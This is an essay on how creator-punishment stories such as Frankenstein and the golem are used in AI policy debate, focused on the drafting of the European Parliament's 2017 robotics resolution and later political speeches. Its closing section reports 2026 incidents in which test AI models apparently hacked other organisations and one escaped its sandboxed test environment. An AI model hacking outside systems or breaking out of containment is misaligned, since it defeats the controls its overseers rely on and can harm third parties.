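# Frankenstein, Prometheus, golems and sorcerer's apprentices in AI policy debate since 2015

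## The stories and the two policies they might support

Four old stories recur in arguments about artificial intelligence: the Greek myth of Prometheus, the Jewish legend of the golem of Prague, Goethe's ballad of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*. Since 2015, legislators, columnists and heads of AI companies have used them, and the European Parliament named two of them in the first recital of a 2017 resolution on robotics. All four are, or nearly are, creator-punishment narratives, in which someone makes or releases a power, loses control of it and suffers for it. The usual fault in such stories is hubris, or overreaching pride. An invocation is a use of one of the four stories in a text about AI, by name or by unmistakable allusion.

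People who invoke the stories usually want a policy that fits one of two models. Under a developer-responsibility model, the state lets companies build AI but holds them responsible for it through liability, safety duties, testing or disclosure. For example, a law might let a firm sell software for reading X-rays but require it to test the software first and compensate any patient whom the software misdiagnosed. Under a capability-pause model, the state halts, caps or bans the building of AI above some level of capability. An example is a five-year ban on training any AI system with more than a set amount of computing power.

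One statute could include both liability and a pause, but the two policies assume different problems. People who favour liability think the problem is how makers behave, while people who favour a pause think it is, at least for now, what the makers are building. Whether the old stories support either view depends a good deal on plot details, which people who cite the stories often get wrong.

### The four plots

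Prometheus is the oldest of the four and fits the pattern worst. In Hesiod's version, Zeus withholds fire from human beings and the titan Prometheus steals it for them. Zeus chains him up, sends an eagle to feed on his liver, and punishes humankind by sending Pandora with her jar of evils. Oancea (2025) notes in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?* that Ovid also credits Prometheus with making mankind out of clay and water. His offence is defying a higher authority, and he and the people he helped could have avoided punishment only if he had left the fire where it was. But the fire itself causes none of this harm. The punishment comes from an angry god rather than a defect in the invention, which may be why so many writers have treated Prometheus as a hero. Goethe's poem about him omits the punishment altogether (Oancea, 2025). An executive who calls a new product Promethean probably means it as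 praise.

A golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. In the best-known telling, Judah Löw, a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague, makes one to protect the Jews of the ghetto from antisemitic attacks. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*, he writes God's name on a slip of paper and puts it in the golem's mouth, then takes it out every Friday evening so that the golem rests on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. In most versions, according to *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014), the golem then starts to become a monster and has to be destroyed. It endangers the ghetto it was made to protect because Löw missed a step of routine maintenance.

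Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", from 1797, is nearly a comedy. A sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fetch water. Tired of carrying pails, the boy uses half-learned magic to make a broom do the work. The broom does it very well, but when the floor is flooded the boy finds that he doesn't know the words to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, but each half becomes a whole broom and the water comes twice as fast. The sorcerer returns, breaks the spell, and remarks that only a master should summon powerful spirits. The boy has endangered himself and his master's house, and he would have been safe if he had learned how to stop the broom before he started it.

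Most people who mention *Frankenstein* have the films in mind rather than the 1818 novel. *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, compares the two versions. In the familiar film, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, the monster wakes up violent, and the townspeople hunt it down. This version is about a defective part, so if it supports any policy, it supports better quality control.

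In the novel, which has no wrong brain, a young man from Geneva named Victor Frankenstein discovers how to give life to dead matter. On the night he succeeds, he looks at the creature and runs out of the room. The creature, still harmless, comes to his bedside, smiles and tries to speak. Victor runs again, this time out of the house, and makes no arrangements for the creature. The creature teaches himself to talk and read, then introduces himself to a family he has been watching and terrifies them. More than two years pass before he and Victor have a conversation, and by then a small boy is dead. The creature asks for a companion. Victor agrees, but tears the female to pieces before finishing her. In revenge the creature kills Victor's bride, Elizabeth, and Victor dies of illness while hunting him. Victor suffers from his experiment, but so do the boy and Elizabeth, who had no say in it.

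### Making the creature, or abandoning it

One reading of *Frankenstein* is that Victor should never have made the creature. The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research centre at Arizona State University, treats this warning against scientific hubris as the common interpretation, though it prefers another. Oancea explains why the warning appeals to readers. They find the creature monstrous partly because a man made it, and people have long expected such presumption to be punished. She compares Victor with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid whose ivory statue comes to life. Pygmalion and his statue do well after he timidly asks the goddess Venus for help, while Victor fares badly after going alone at what he calls "the citadel of nature".

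The novel also contains a decision not to build, which people who cite it in policy debates could use more than they do. Halfway through making a second creature, Victor reflects that she will be a reasoning being who "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation", and that the pair might have children and endanger the human species. He stops because he expects the new being to be capable, unbound by anyone's promises and able to multiply. Few fictional episodes match the reasoning behind a capability pause so closely, and an advocate of a pause can quote it. An opponent can reply that Victor stops late, when one creature is already at large and watching him, and that this creature then kills Elizabeth in revenge.

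The other answer is that Victor's fault was to abandon his creature. Winner built his reading on the scene in the Alps where the creature argues his case, telling Victor, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine". Victor admits he then felt, for the first time, what a creator owes his creature. For Winner, the issue in the book is the plight of things that people create "but not in a context of sufficient care", and he thought Victor's problem had become a whole culture's.

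Read with his preceding chapter, Winner's plea for kindness is also a case for keeping some identifiable person answerable. In that chapter he argued that large technical systems give everyone inside them an excuse, and called them "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". One of his examples came from AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had observed that a programmer may set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so cannot claim full knowledge of what it will do, or "full responsibility and credit" for it. Minsky was thinking of credit, but Winner asked who would take the blame if such a program became lethal.

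The French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012), in *Love Your Monsters*, put the same reading more bluntly. Dr. Frankenstein's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it. Latour was writing about environmental politics, with genetically modified food as the current monster, and he concluded from the novel that the goal must not be to stop inventing and intervening. He wanted to keep the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a possible harm before science is certain of it, but not as a rule of abstention. Properly understood, he wrote, it means that "unexpected consequences are attached to their initiators", who must follow them all the way through. That is close to a liability rule. Winner asked the people who build and maintain technology to reconsider their work, which could lead them to decide not to build, so only Latour's version of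 the duty of care rules out a ban.

In *Love Your Scapegoats*, the Australian writer Clive Hamilton replied that Latour's parable fits only if somebody rewrites the plot. In Hamilton's version, the true maker is Victor's chemistry professor, who glories in the creature instead of fleeing from it, and Victor is only the anxious assistant. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for modified food, because the companies that build the largest models sell them, update them and give speeches about them. A duty not to abandon one's creation would do little to restrain a maker who is devoted to it. For care to restrain such a maker, somebody else must be able to specify what the maker owes and enforce it, which Latour's talk of love leaves out.

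The abandonment reading seems to fit the novel better, because the creature is benign until people reject him. But it may still be less influential than the hubris reading. If most listeners know only that a scientist played God and suffered for it, they will think of hubris when a speaker says "Frankenstein" in a debate.

The golem and apprentice stories can also support two policies, which are not starting or keeping the means to stop. Barthelmess and Furbach group the golem with the Tower of Babel and the serpent's promise in Eden, as stories in which people are punished for trying to be godlike. On that view, Löw's mistake was making the golem at all. The story also contains evidence against this reading, because the golem protects the ghetto as long as the rabbi removes the slip every Friday. A legislator guided by that detail would require an off switch and a schedule for using it.

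In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the missing stop word suggests the same policy, but the sorcerer's closing remark suggests a licensing system in which masters may cast the spell and apprentices may not. Licensing falls between the two policies. It fits with developer responsibility if regulators license any firm that passes their tests, but it amounts to a pause if no firm could hope to get a licence.

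### Asimov, Wiener and Musk

By the 1940s, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of the Frankenstein plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", and in a 1942 story he set out three laws for his fictional robots: a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Barthelmess and Furbach write that he wanted to keep people safe without having to destroy the robot. They also point out that if the maker has to install such laws, the robot must be dangerous without them. So although Asimov meant to mock the old fear, his solution made the manufacturer responsible for safety.

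Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took the stories more seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat their programmer. Because such machines work faster than people do, an operator may not understand what a machine is doing until the damage is complete. We may "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". If the charm to stop the broom had been somewhere in the sorcerer's library, Wiener suggested, the apprentice might have drowned while looking it up. An operator therefore needs both a way to stop the machine and the information to use it in time. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they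 put into the machine is the one they really want.

Four years later Wiener developed the point at book length in *God and Golem, Inc.* Magic in the old tales, he observed, is literal-minded and grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for. His grimmest example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment for his son's death in a factory. A learning machine told to win a war game might likewise win it even if that meant exterminating its own side. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle he could use to take over. But he doubted such safeguards would be enough, because engineers can design a harmless way of failing only for dangers they have already recognised.

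On the last page, Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, but he did not advocate a ban. He considered making automata a legitimate part of human curiosity and thought that fixed limits on curiosity stultify the mind. He reserved his scorn for what he called gadget worshipers, people who hand a dangerous decision to a machine partly to avoid answering for it. As he used them, the stories of the golem and the apprentice support duties on builders and users.

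Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought this tradition into the current debate on 24 October 2014, at a symposium of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Silicon Republic reported that an audience member asked him for his thoughts on AI. Musk guessed that it was probably the biggest threat to human existence and added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he said, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". Musk named no literary source, but the plot is that of the sorcerer's apprentice, except that no sorcerer comes home to fix things.

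In the answer in which Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", he also said he was increasingly inclined towards "some regulatory oversight", national and perhaps international. He did not ask anyone to stop, according to the fuller transcript in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Taken by itself, though, the image implies that nobody should summon the demon at all, and it got more attention than his support for oversight. It supplied the headline for Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* later contrasted Musk with Latour as though they disagreed about whether to go on making monsters.

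### Five questions for any invocation

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause, someone to blame and a remedy. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour. One reporter writes about the manufacturer's negligence, another about doctors who rely too much on machines, and a third about a technology that has escaped human control. News researchers call the third the runaway-technology frame. If the reporters' readers then favour different laws, that may be a framing effect, which is a change in opinion or behaviour caused by how someone presents the same facts.

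A story about a creator's punishment is a convenient frame because it already has a culprit. The remedy is much less settled, as Musk's answer shows, and readers can easily infer one that the text doesn't contain. Five questions help to prevent this. An invented sentence from a parliamentary debate can serve as an example: "The AI companies are playing Frankenstein, and Parliament should make them pay for whatever their creature does."

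1. Who is the creator? Here it is the AI companies. Other speakers give the part to "science" or "humanity", which leaves a legislature with nobody in particular to regulate.
2. What is the fault? The sentence leaves this open. "Playing Frankenstein" might mean making the creature or neglecting it, and a careful coder would write "unclear" and not fill the gap from the novel.
3. Who is harmed? The speaker names no victims, though the companies would presumably be paying members of the public. A speaker who named the whole human species would have prepared the ground for something more drastic than compensation.
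4. What remedy does the speaker ask for? Payment, which means liability and so the developer-responsibility model. Change the ending to "Parliament should stop them before the creature wakes" and the same monster supports a pause.
5. Does the speaker endorse the story or mock it? This one endorses it.

Some writers invoke these stories to dismiss fear of AI as myth or superstition. For example, the editor's introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker lists the Sorcerer's Apprentice and Frankenstein alongside the Y2K bug and nanotechnological grey goo as scares that can always find an audience. Anyone who only searched for the word "Frankenstein" would count that as alarm. Writers who dismiss the fear can still favor restrictions. Barthelmess and Furbach trace the fear of robots to religion and the industrial revolution and deny that robots pose any real menace, but they also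 propose a ban on building robots that harm people, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, with military drones in mind.

### What a causal claim needs

Even a perfect count of references to these stories would not show that any of them changed a law. A story shapes policy only if lawmakers encounter it, accept its diagnosis, and write that diagnosis into a text that becomes policy, and only if the policy would otherwise have been different. Political scientists test such a claim in a single case through process tracing, which means looking for evidence of each step the claim implies.

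A politician's encounter with the story is the easiest step to document, since it often appears in a transcript or draft. It is harder to show that the politician adopted the story's diagnosis, because someone who already wanted a liability law may use Frankenstein to argue for it. It helps to know which came first, and whether the politician's reasons match the fault in the story or would be the same without it. A recital, one of the opening clauses that explain why a body is acting, imposes no obligations, so the diagnosis must also appear in the provisions that impose duties or prohibitions.

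The final step is to compare the law with the one the same legislature would have passed without the story. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the nearest substitutes are earlier drafts and the laws of other countries. More ordinary explanations, such as existing product-liability rules, lobbying or a recent scandal, also deserve fair consideration. If legislators elsewhere wrote much the same liability rule without mentioning a golem, the golem story probably made no difference.

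## The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution, from draft to vote

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots that mentions Frankenstein's monster in its first recital. This is the best-known official use of *Frankenstein* in AI policy. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Earlier drafts survive, so a reader can compare the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), with the draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), and see who tried to change what. The comparison is useful because earlier drafts are among the few available substitutes for a law that was never passed.

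The resolution was a request for legislation, with an annex of recommendations. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU laws, so Parliament has to ask it for a proposal. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee, in this case the Committee on Legal Affairs.

### Frankenstein in the first recital

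Recital A lists Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and the robot of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and uses them only to illustrate that "people have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", usually ones that look human. It does not mention anyone losing control of a creation. The list includes both Pygmalion, whose statue makes him happy, and Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* has factory-made workers exterminate nearly the whole human race. On the five questions, the recital gives "people" as the creator and identifies no fault, victim or remedy. It counts as an invocation because it names two of the stories, but Delvaux used them to show that the wish for such machines is old.

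The first file of committee amendments, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October 2016, contains two proposals to delete recital A. Amendment 5 came from Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, and amendment 6 from three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg. None of them gave a reason, but the three liberals also tried to replace recital B, in which humankind "stands on the threshold of an era" of sophisticated robots, with a sentence about the falling marginal cost of goods and services, so they probably just wanted a drier text. They had a point about recital B. Two years after the vote, Clifford Chance's *Regulating robots* (2019), a law firm's article, quoted it as if a deep American voice were reading it over the start of a Tom Cruise film.

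By contrast, Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member, proposed in amendment 7 to add "as well as feared" to the recital's statement that people had fantasised about building intelligent machines. The addition would have brought the recital somewhat closer to a story in which the creator is punished, since fear implies that something might go wrong.

The committee accepted neither the deletions nor the addition, and recital A reached the final vote as Delvaux had drafted it. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) records the committee's final vote on 12 January 2017 as 17 to 2 with 2 abstentions. None of the four members who wanted the recital deleted took part, but their absence can't explain much, because the committee adopted other wording from all four.

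### The warning that members cut

Recital I of the draft contained the plot missing from recital A, in which a creator is punished by the creation, but it gave no literary name. Delvaux wrote there that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and might even threaten the survival of the species. Anyone searching the draft for "Frankenstein" would have found the harmless recital A and missed this alarming one. Even this warning implies that people should prepare, not that they should stop, because Delvaux made the danger conditional on a lack of preparation.

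Five amendments to recital I appear in the October file:

- Delvaux herself replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" and kept the rest.
- Dzhambazki changed the condition from a failure to prepare to a failure to monitor closely.
- Notis Marias, a Greek member, added that AI might surpass human intellect "to some degree".
- Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg deleted the whole recital.
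- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, cut everything after the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect.

The committee's version, which became recital P of the resolution, in effect combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's longer timescale. It states that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", without explaining why that would matter. Marias had also proposed a new recital on the "alienation of human nature" by the unconditional development of robotics, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. This proposal, which was also left out, was about as close as any member came to a charge of hubris.

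Members cut the draft's optimistic speculation as well as its fearful passages. Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki all proposed deleting its promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. The editing looks more like a general retreat from speculation than a decision against one particular story, although it also removed a sober recital about the practical risks of faulty code and hacked robots.

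Parliament dropped the story about losing control but strengthened the demand for human control, which the story might have supported. Paragraph 3 of the resolution calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", which goes further than any paragraph in the draft's main text. In their formal opinions, the Civil Liberties committee had asked for robots to obey human beings and remain under their control, and the Employment committee had asked for design processes that would ensure human control.

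Parliament never came close to calling for a halt or cap on building AI above some level of capability, and the resolution contains neither. The Civil Liberties committee, by 47 votes to none with 2 abstentions, repeated an earlier demand for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, but the resolution's principles cover civil uses and it does not include the ban. The Employment committee considered it "impossible to hold back technological progress", though it also wanted to know whether some kinds of automation might need restrictions or a ban. Members added to recital B of the resolution that the legislature should act "without stifling innovation", and they insisted in recital U that the new rules must not affect research.

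### The golem as a problem for industry

While members were amending the draft, the committee also had an expert study of it, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, which Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the Université d'Artois in France, finished in October 2016. Nevejans (2016) accepted the claim in recital A that people have always fantasised about intelligent machines, but she thought this history was a reason to avoid the term "smart robot". Westerners have grown up with Greek and Hebrew tales, "particularly the myth of Golem", and with later novels about creators who lose control, so she thought a law on "smart robots" might frighten them and hold back the robotics industry. In Japan, by contrast, the comic-book robot Astro Boy and the Shinto belief that things have souls had, in her view, made robots welcome.

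Nevejans cited no survey for either side of that contrast, so it is best treated as a hypothesis about public opinion. Parliament was apparently not worried, since it kept the phrase "smart autonomous robots".

Up to this point she treats the golem myth almost dismissively, as an obstacle to business. But she went on to write that the fear was no longer confined to fiction, and that warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015 had revived it, "and not without justification". She called Delvaux's point that humanity must keep the capacity to control its creations "worth reiterating", which makes her one of the few defenders of the passage that members then cut.

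Nevejans also considered a recommendation by the American computer scientist Bill Joy that researchers stop work in fields that might prove too dangerous to monitor. She preferred to identify those fields and regulate them, perhaps through a new European agency, without necessarily banning the research. For example, she thought self-replicating robots, especially microscopic ones, would need strict outside control, and she wanted similar treatment for any research intended to make a robot conscious. For Nevejans, then, the myth exaggerated the danger of ordinary robots, and strict supervision of a few kinds of research would reduce the real danger and calm the public.

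### Who pays when a robot does harm

Most of the resolution's legal content concerns compensation. Under the EU's 1985 product-liability directive, a producer pays for damage from a defective product if the victim can prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. Suppose a cleaning robot learns from its surroundings after it is sold and knocks someone down the stairs. The manufacturer can argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn.

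In recital S of the draft, Delvaux wrote that the ordinary liability rules were insufficient and that new ones should focus on how a machine could be held responsible, "partly or entirely", for what it did. Two centre-right members, Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka, proposed a cautious alternative, which recital AB of the resolution follows closely. That recital leaves open whether the ordinary rules are enough and, if they are not, calls for clarity about the liability of "various actors", meaning manufacturers, operators, owners and users. Other liability provisions also changed between the draft and the resolution.

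| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach" |
| Effect of the robot's autonomy | More autonomy lowers other parties' responsibility | More autonomy raises the trainer's responsibility |
| Electronic persons | An option, with "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with a duty to make good damage |

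Under strict liability, the victim has to prove the damage and its cause but not that anyone was careless. Under the risk management approach, liability falls on whoever could have reduced the risk and dealt with its effects. Leaving the choice to the Commission made the request vaguer, though not necessarily more favourable to manufacturers. A later study for the same committee, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), combined the two approaches by recommending strict liability for the party best able to control the risk.

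Parliament also changed how a robot's autonomy affects liability. Under the draft, the better a robot could learn for itself, the less liable other people would be for its behaviour, although whoever had "educated" it for a long time would be more liable. A manufacturer could have reduced its liability by making its robots more independent. In paragraph 56 of the final text, greater autonomy increases the trainer's responsibility, and members added that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". This is close to the reading of *Frankenstein* in which Victor's fault is abandoning his creature, since a person who trains a machine can't use its independence as an excuse. The match is imperfect because the trainer may be the customer rather than the manufacturer.

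Recital M applies more directly to makers. It states that people who develop and sell AI must build in security and ethics from the start and "must be prepared to accept legal liability" for the quality of what they produce. This is the resolution's plainest statement of the developer-responsibility model. It comes almost word for word from amendment 40, by Schaake and van Miltenburg, two of the members who had tried to delete Frankenstein and the golem from the opening page. They evidently did not think the case for developer liability needed those references.

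Parliament also asked for compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, with a fund for uninsured damage. One option, in paragraph 59(c), would limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to such a fund. Manufacturers might well welcome that, since they would pay a known contribution instead of an unknown future bill.

### Electronic persons

Paragraph 59(f) drew the criticism that got the resolution into trouble. It was the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to study. Under this option, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could, in the long run, have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The model is presumably the company, which can own money, sign contracts and pay damages although it is not a human being. Parliament did not recommend adopting the option.

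Nevejans had criticised the draft version of this idea. She argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the robot, the law could deal with that person directly, and electronic personhood would be unnecessary. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine with no consciousness or will as an independent actor, which she considered impossible. She thought insurance and a compensation fund would serve victims better. She also asked what rights a robot person would have, and whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. She thought supporters of personhood had a "fanciful vision of the robot" that came from science-fiction novels and films.

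Nevejans's accusation about science fiction is weaker than the rest of her case. As she acknowledged, Delvaux's draft tied personhood to the payment of damages, not to any inner life. Her argument that personhood is a detour does not depend on where the idea came from. Her examples of robots on leave work best against the draft, which referred to a robot's "rights" and suggested that a fund might receive payments for the robot's services. Parliament removed both, so the final version is more modest than its reputation suggests.

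A more practical objection is that electronic personhood could protect the maker. If the robot owes the money and its fund runs out, the victim may have nobody else to sue. If contributors to the fund also had limited liability, a manufacturer could pay in once and leave the robot liable for any further harm, much as Victor Frankenstein abandoned responsibility for his creature.

By the plenary debate on 15 February 2017, Delvaux was on the defensive. Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, reported that she began by clarifying that robots are not human beings and would not be treated as such. Members' other concerns were jobs and liability. The amendments reflect this, as the only recital members removed between the committee's report and the final vote was about jobs, not monsters or personhood. It contained a suggestion, originally from Synadinos, that the EU should examine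 a tax on robots' work to pay for retraining people who had lost their jobs.

The headlines were more dramatic than the text. The French bioethics site Genethique asked in the title of its article *European Parliament* whether Parliament was making robots the equals of men. The site considered questions about robots legitimate but thought the committee had answered them wrongly and made the report worse with its amendments. An article on the legal news site JD Supra had Frankenstein in its title but was about liability, particularly who should pay when a robot is no longer a simple tool. These are specialist outlets, so they are poor evidence of what the wider public thought of the resolution, but they suggest how Frankenstein's monster could attract attention to a text about insurance.

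In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personhood. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that science fiction and sensational news stories had distorted how people saw robots. Much as Nevejans's study had, they also argued that a robot should not have human rights and that a company's legal personality depends on the people who run it.

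The Commission had been polite about the committee's initiative but had promised little. In a speech published as *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), its representative told a seminar at the Parliament that the initiative came "at the right time" and raised important questions. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 left out electronic personhood, but the Commission kept working on liability and eventually proposed new rules.

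### Asimov's laws and the kill switch

Recital T makes more use of a different piece of fiction, Asimov's laws, under which a robot may not harm people and must obey them. Parliament wrote that the laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers ..." because they cannot be converted into machine code. A programmer can write an instruction to stop when a sensor detects an obstacle, but "do not injure a human being" requires the robot to judge what counts as injury and what will cause it.

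In the draft, the recital on Asimov's laws applied only "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Synadinos proposed deleting the reference to Asimov too. Comodini Cachia and another member, Michał Boni, proposed dropping the phrase about self-awareness and adding a reference to robots with built-in autonomy. The final text makes both changes.

Nevejans objected that all this misread Asimov, who had made his laws vague on purpose so that the plots would be interesting, and had addressed them to robots, never to people. That is right as literary criticism, but recital T is still a sensible enough rule for legislators. It is also the only place in the resolution where a story comes with an instruction about who must do what. The Civil Liberties committee, for which Boni was rapporteur, paraphrased the first two laws in its opinion without naming Asimov.

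The annex contains more detailed duties. Its code of conduct for engineers is voluntary and treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". There is also a "licence for designers", which tells them, among other things, to:

- include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", so far as reasonable design objectives allow;
- make it possible to reconstruct the steps by which a robot reached a decision;
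- make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot;
- get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

The licence is a list of instructions, despite its name, and the annex gives no authority the power to issue, refuse or revoke it. The closest thing to a power to stop research is in the code for research ethics committees, under which a committee should consider withdrawing approval from a study if its researchers are conducting it unethically.

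The annex gives an engineering reason for reversibility, the ability to undo a robot's last actions, which it calls a necessary condition of control. Factory machines also had emergency stop buttons long before the committee's work. The kill-switch clause therefore need not have come from the old stories, although the sorcerer's apprentice lacked such a switch and the rabbi's slip of paper in the golem's mouth works as one. The clause was already in Delvaux's draft in the same words, so the amendments don't show where it came from.

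### Did the stories produce the liability rules?

Every member who opened the draft read about Frankenstein and the golem first, but there is little evidence that the stories influenced the resolution by persuading members of their diagnosis. Recital A contains no diagnosis, and members removed the passage in recital I that did. None of the resolution's numbered paragraphs refers to the monsters.

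The order of events is also evidence against the stories' influence. According to the explanatory statement in the European Parliament's draft, the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015, mainly to draft civil law rules. The committee had therefore settled on the kind of remedy it wanted sixteen months before Delvaux's draft appeared. The explanatory statement does not mention *Frankenstein* or any similar story, though a member may have had one in mind in January 2015, three months after Musk's remark about summoning the demon. The reasons it gives for the project are the spread of robots from factories into daily life and the risk that member states would pass conflicting laws. Those reasons, together with the gaps in the 1985 directive, would be enough to lead a committee responsible for civil law to request liability rules.

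Amendment 6 gives a rough idea of how the resolution would have read without the monsters. Had the committee accepted it, the text would have begun with the new industrial revolution, and members could have left every provision on insurance, strict liability and kill switches unchanged. The stories may still have influenced Delvaux or her advisers before anyone wrote anything down. To show that they did, a historian would need evidence such as working-group minutes in which a member used the golem story to argue for compulsory insurance.

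The case for Asimov's influence on the resolution is slightly stronger. Recital T uses his laws to assign duties to designers, producers and operators, and the Civil Liberties committee's demand that robots obey human beings resembles his second law. But members could have got the idea of human control from engineers, and Asimov wrote his robots as an attempt to move away from *Frankenstein*.

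## What lawmakers and officials said in speeches and hearings

Members of the European Parliament had more than eight months to take the frightening parts out of a draft, but a politician speaking to an assembly or on television has no committee to do that. In 2019 Boris Johnson told the United Nations the story of Prometheus and the eagle to mock such fears. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who shared them, warned that Frankenstein's monster was on the loose. Neither used his story to ask for damages from AI companies or a general halt to their work.

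A dated record of such remarks can show who used a story and for what purpose, but not whether it persuaded anyone. The record may also make the stories look more common than they are, because a reporter choosing one line from a long interview will probably quote the one that mentions a monster.

### Prometheus at the United Nations

In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, delivered on 24 September, British prime minister Johnson (2019) spoke mostly about technology. He told the Prometheus myth accurately, including the tube of fennel that held the stolen fire, but he told it in order to reject it. He called the idea that the gods punish any scientific advance "a trope as old as literature". He said Greek poets used to curse inventors because, without the ship, for example, Jason could not have reached Colchis and the misfortunes that followed would not have happened. Johnson compared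 this attitude with the belief in 1829 that the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive, and with present-day opposition to vaccines. He said he totally rejected "this anti-scientific pessimism".

Johnson's use of the myth is dismissive, but the speech around it is full of alarm, and a few minutes earlier he had raised a modern form of the same fear in earnest. He said human beings had controlled their earlier tools, from the printing press to the technology of the atomic age, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He imagined a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that would "pretend to take orders" while it watched its owner. A household servant that only pretends to obey resembles the sorcerer's apprentice's broom much more than anything in the Prometheus myth does. Johnson also asked whether AI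 would bring robots to wash and care for the old or "pink eyed terminators" to cull the human race.

Johnson's proposals were mild. He wanted common global principles, technology with safeguards designed in from the start, more say for governments in technical standards bodies, and a summit in London the following year. He said academic committees, company boardrooms and industry standards groups were "writing the rulebooks of the future", but he proposed no penalty if they got it wrong and nobody to impose one. Much of his worry was about governments that use technology for surveillance and censorship, and suing manufacturers would do little to stop them.

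At least one news service missed Johnson's point about science. *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (UN News, 2019) reported his fears about AI running out of control, but treated the Prometheus passage as a remark about Brexit. The mistake is understandable, because Johnson had joked that the eagle's endless returns to Prometheus's liver were a bit like Brexit, if some members of his parliament had their way, and the UK's Supreme Court had ruled that same day that his suspension of parliament was unlawful.

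### Gallego's Frankenstein

By the time Gallego used *Frankenstein*, there were reports of AI systems escaping. On 10 August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. According to the letter, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in recent weeks that models they were testing had hacked other organisations. OpenAI had meant to test one of these models without internet access, but the model exploited an unknown security flaw and reportedly got out of its test environment.

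Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, then warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent.

In September 2026 Gallego, a Democrat, compared AI to Frankenstein's monster in a message quoted in Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026). He said that the internet had no autonomy when people turned it on and that nobody had built a nuclear weapon that could choose when to fall, but that with AI "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose". He was probably also the speaker quoted in the headline of *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar article about American lawmakers who wanted guardrails for AI before the midterm elections. It was published earlier that week, on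 14 September. Gallego had been on CNN's *State of the Union* the day before, according to *'WE HAVE TO WIPE (TRUMP) OUT'* (Bonilla, 2026), a post on a conservative site complaining about a different part of the interview.

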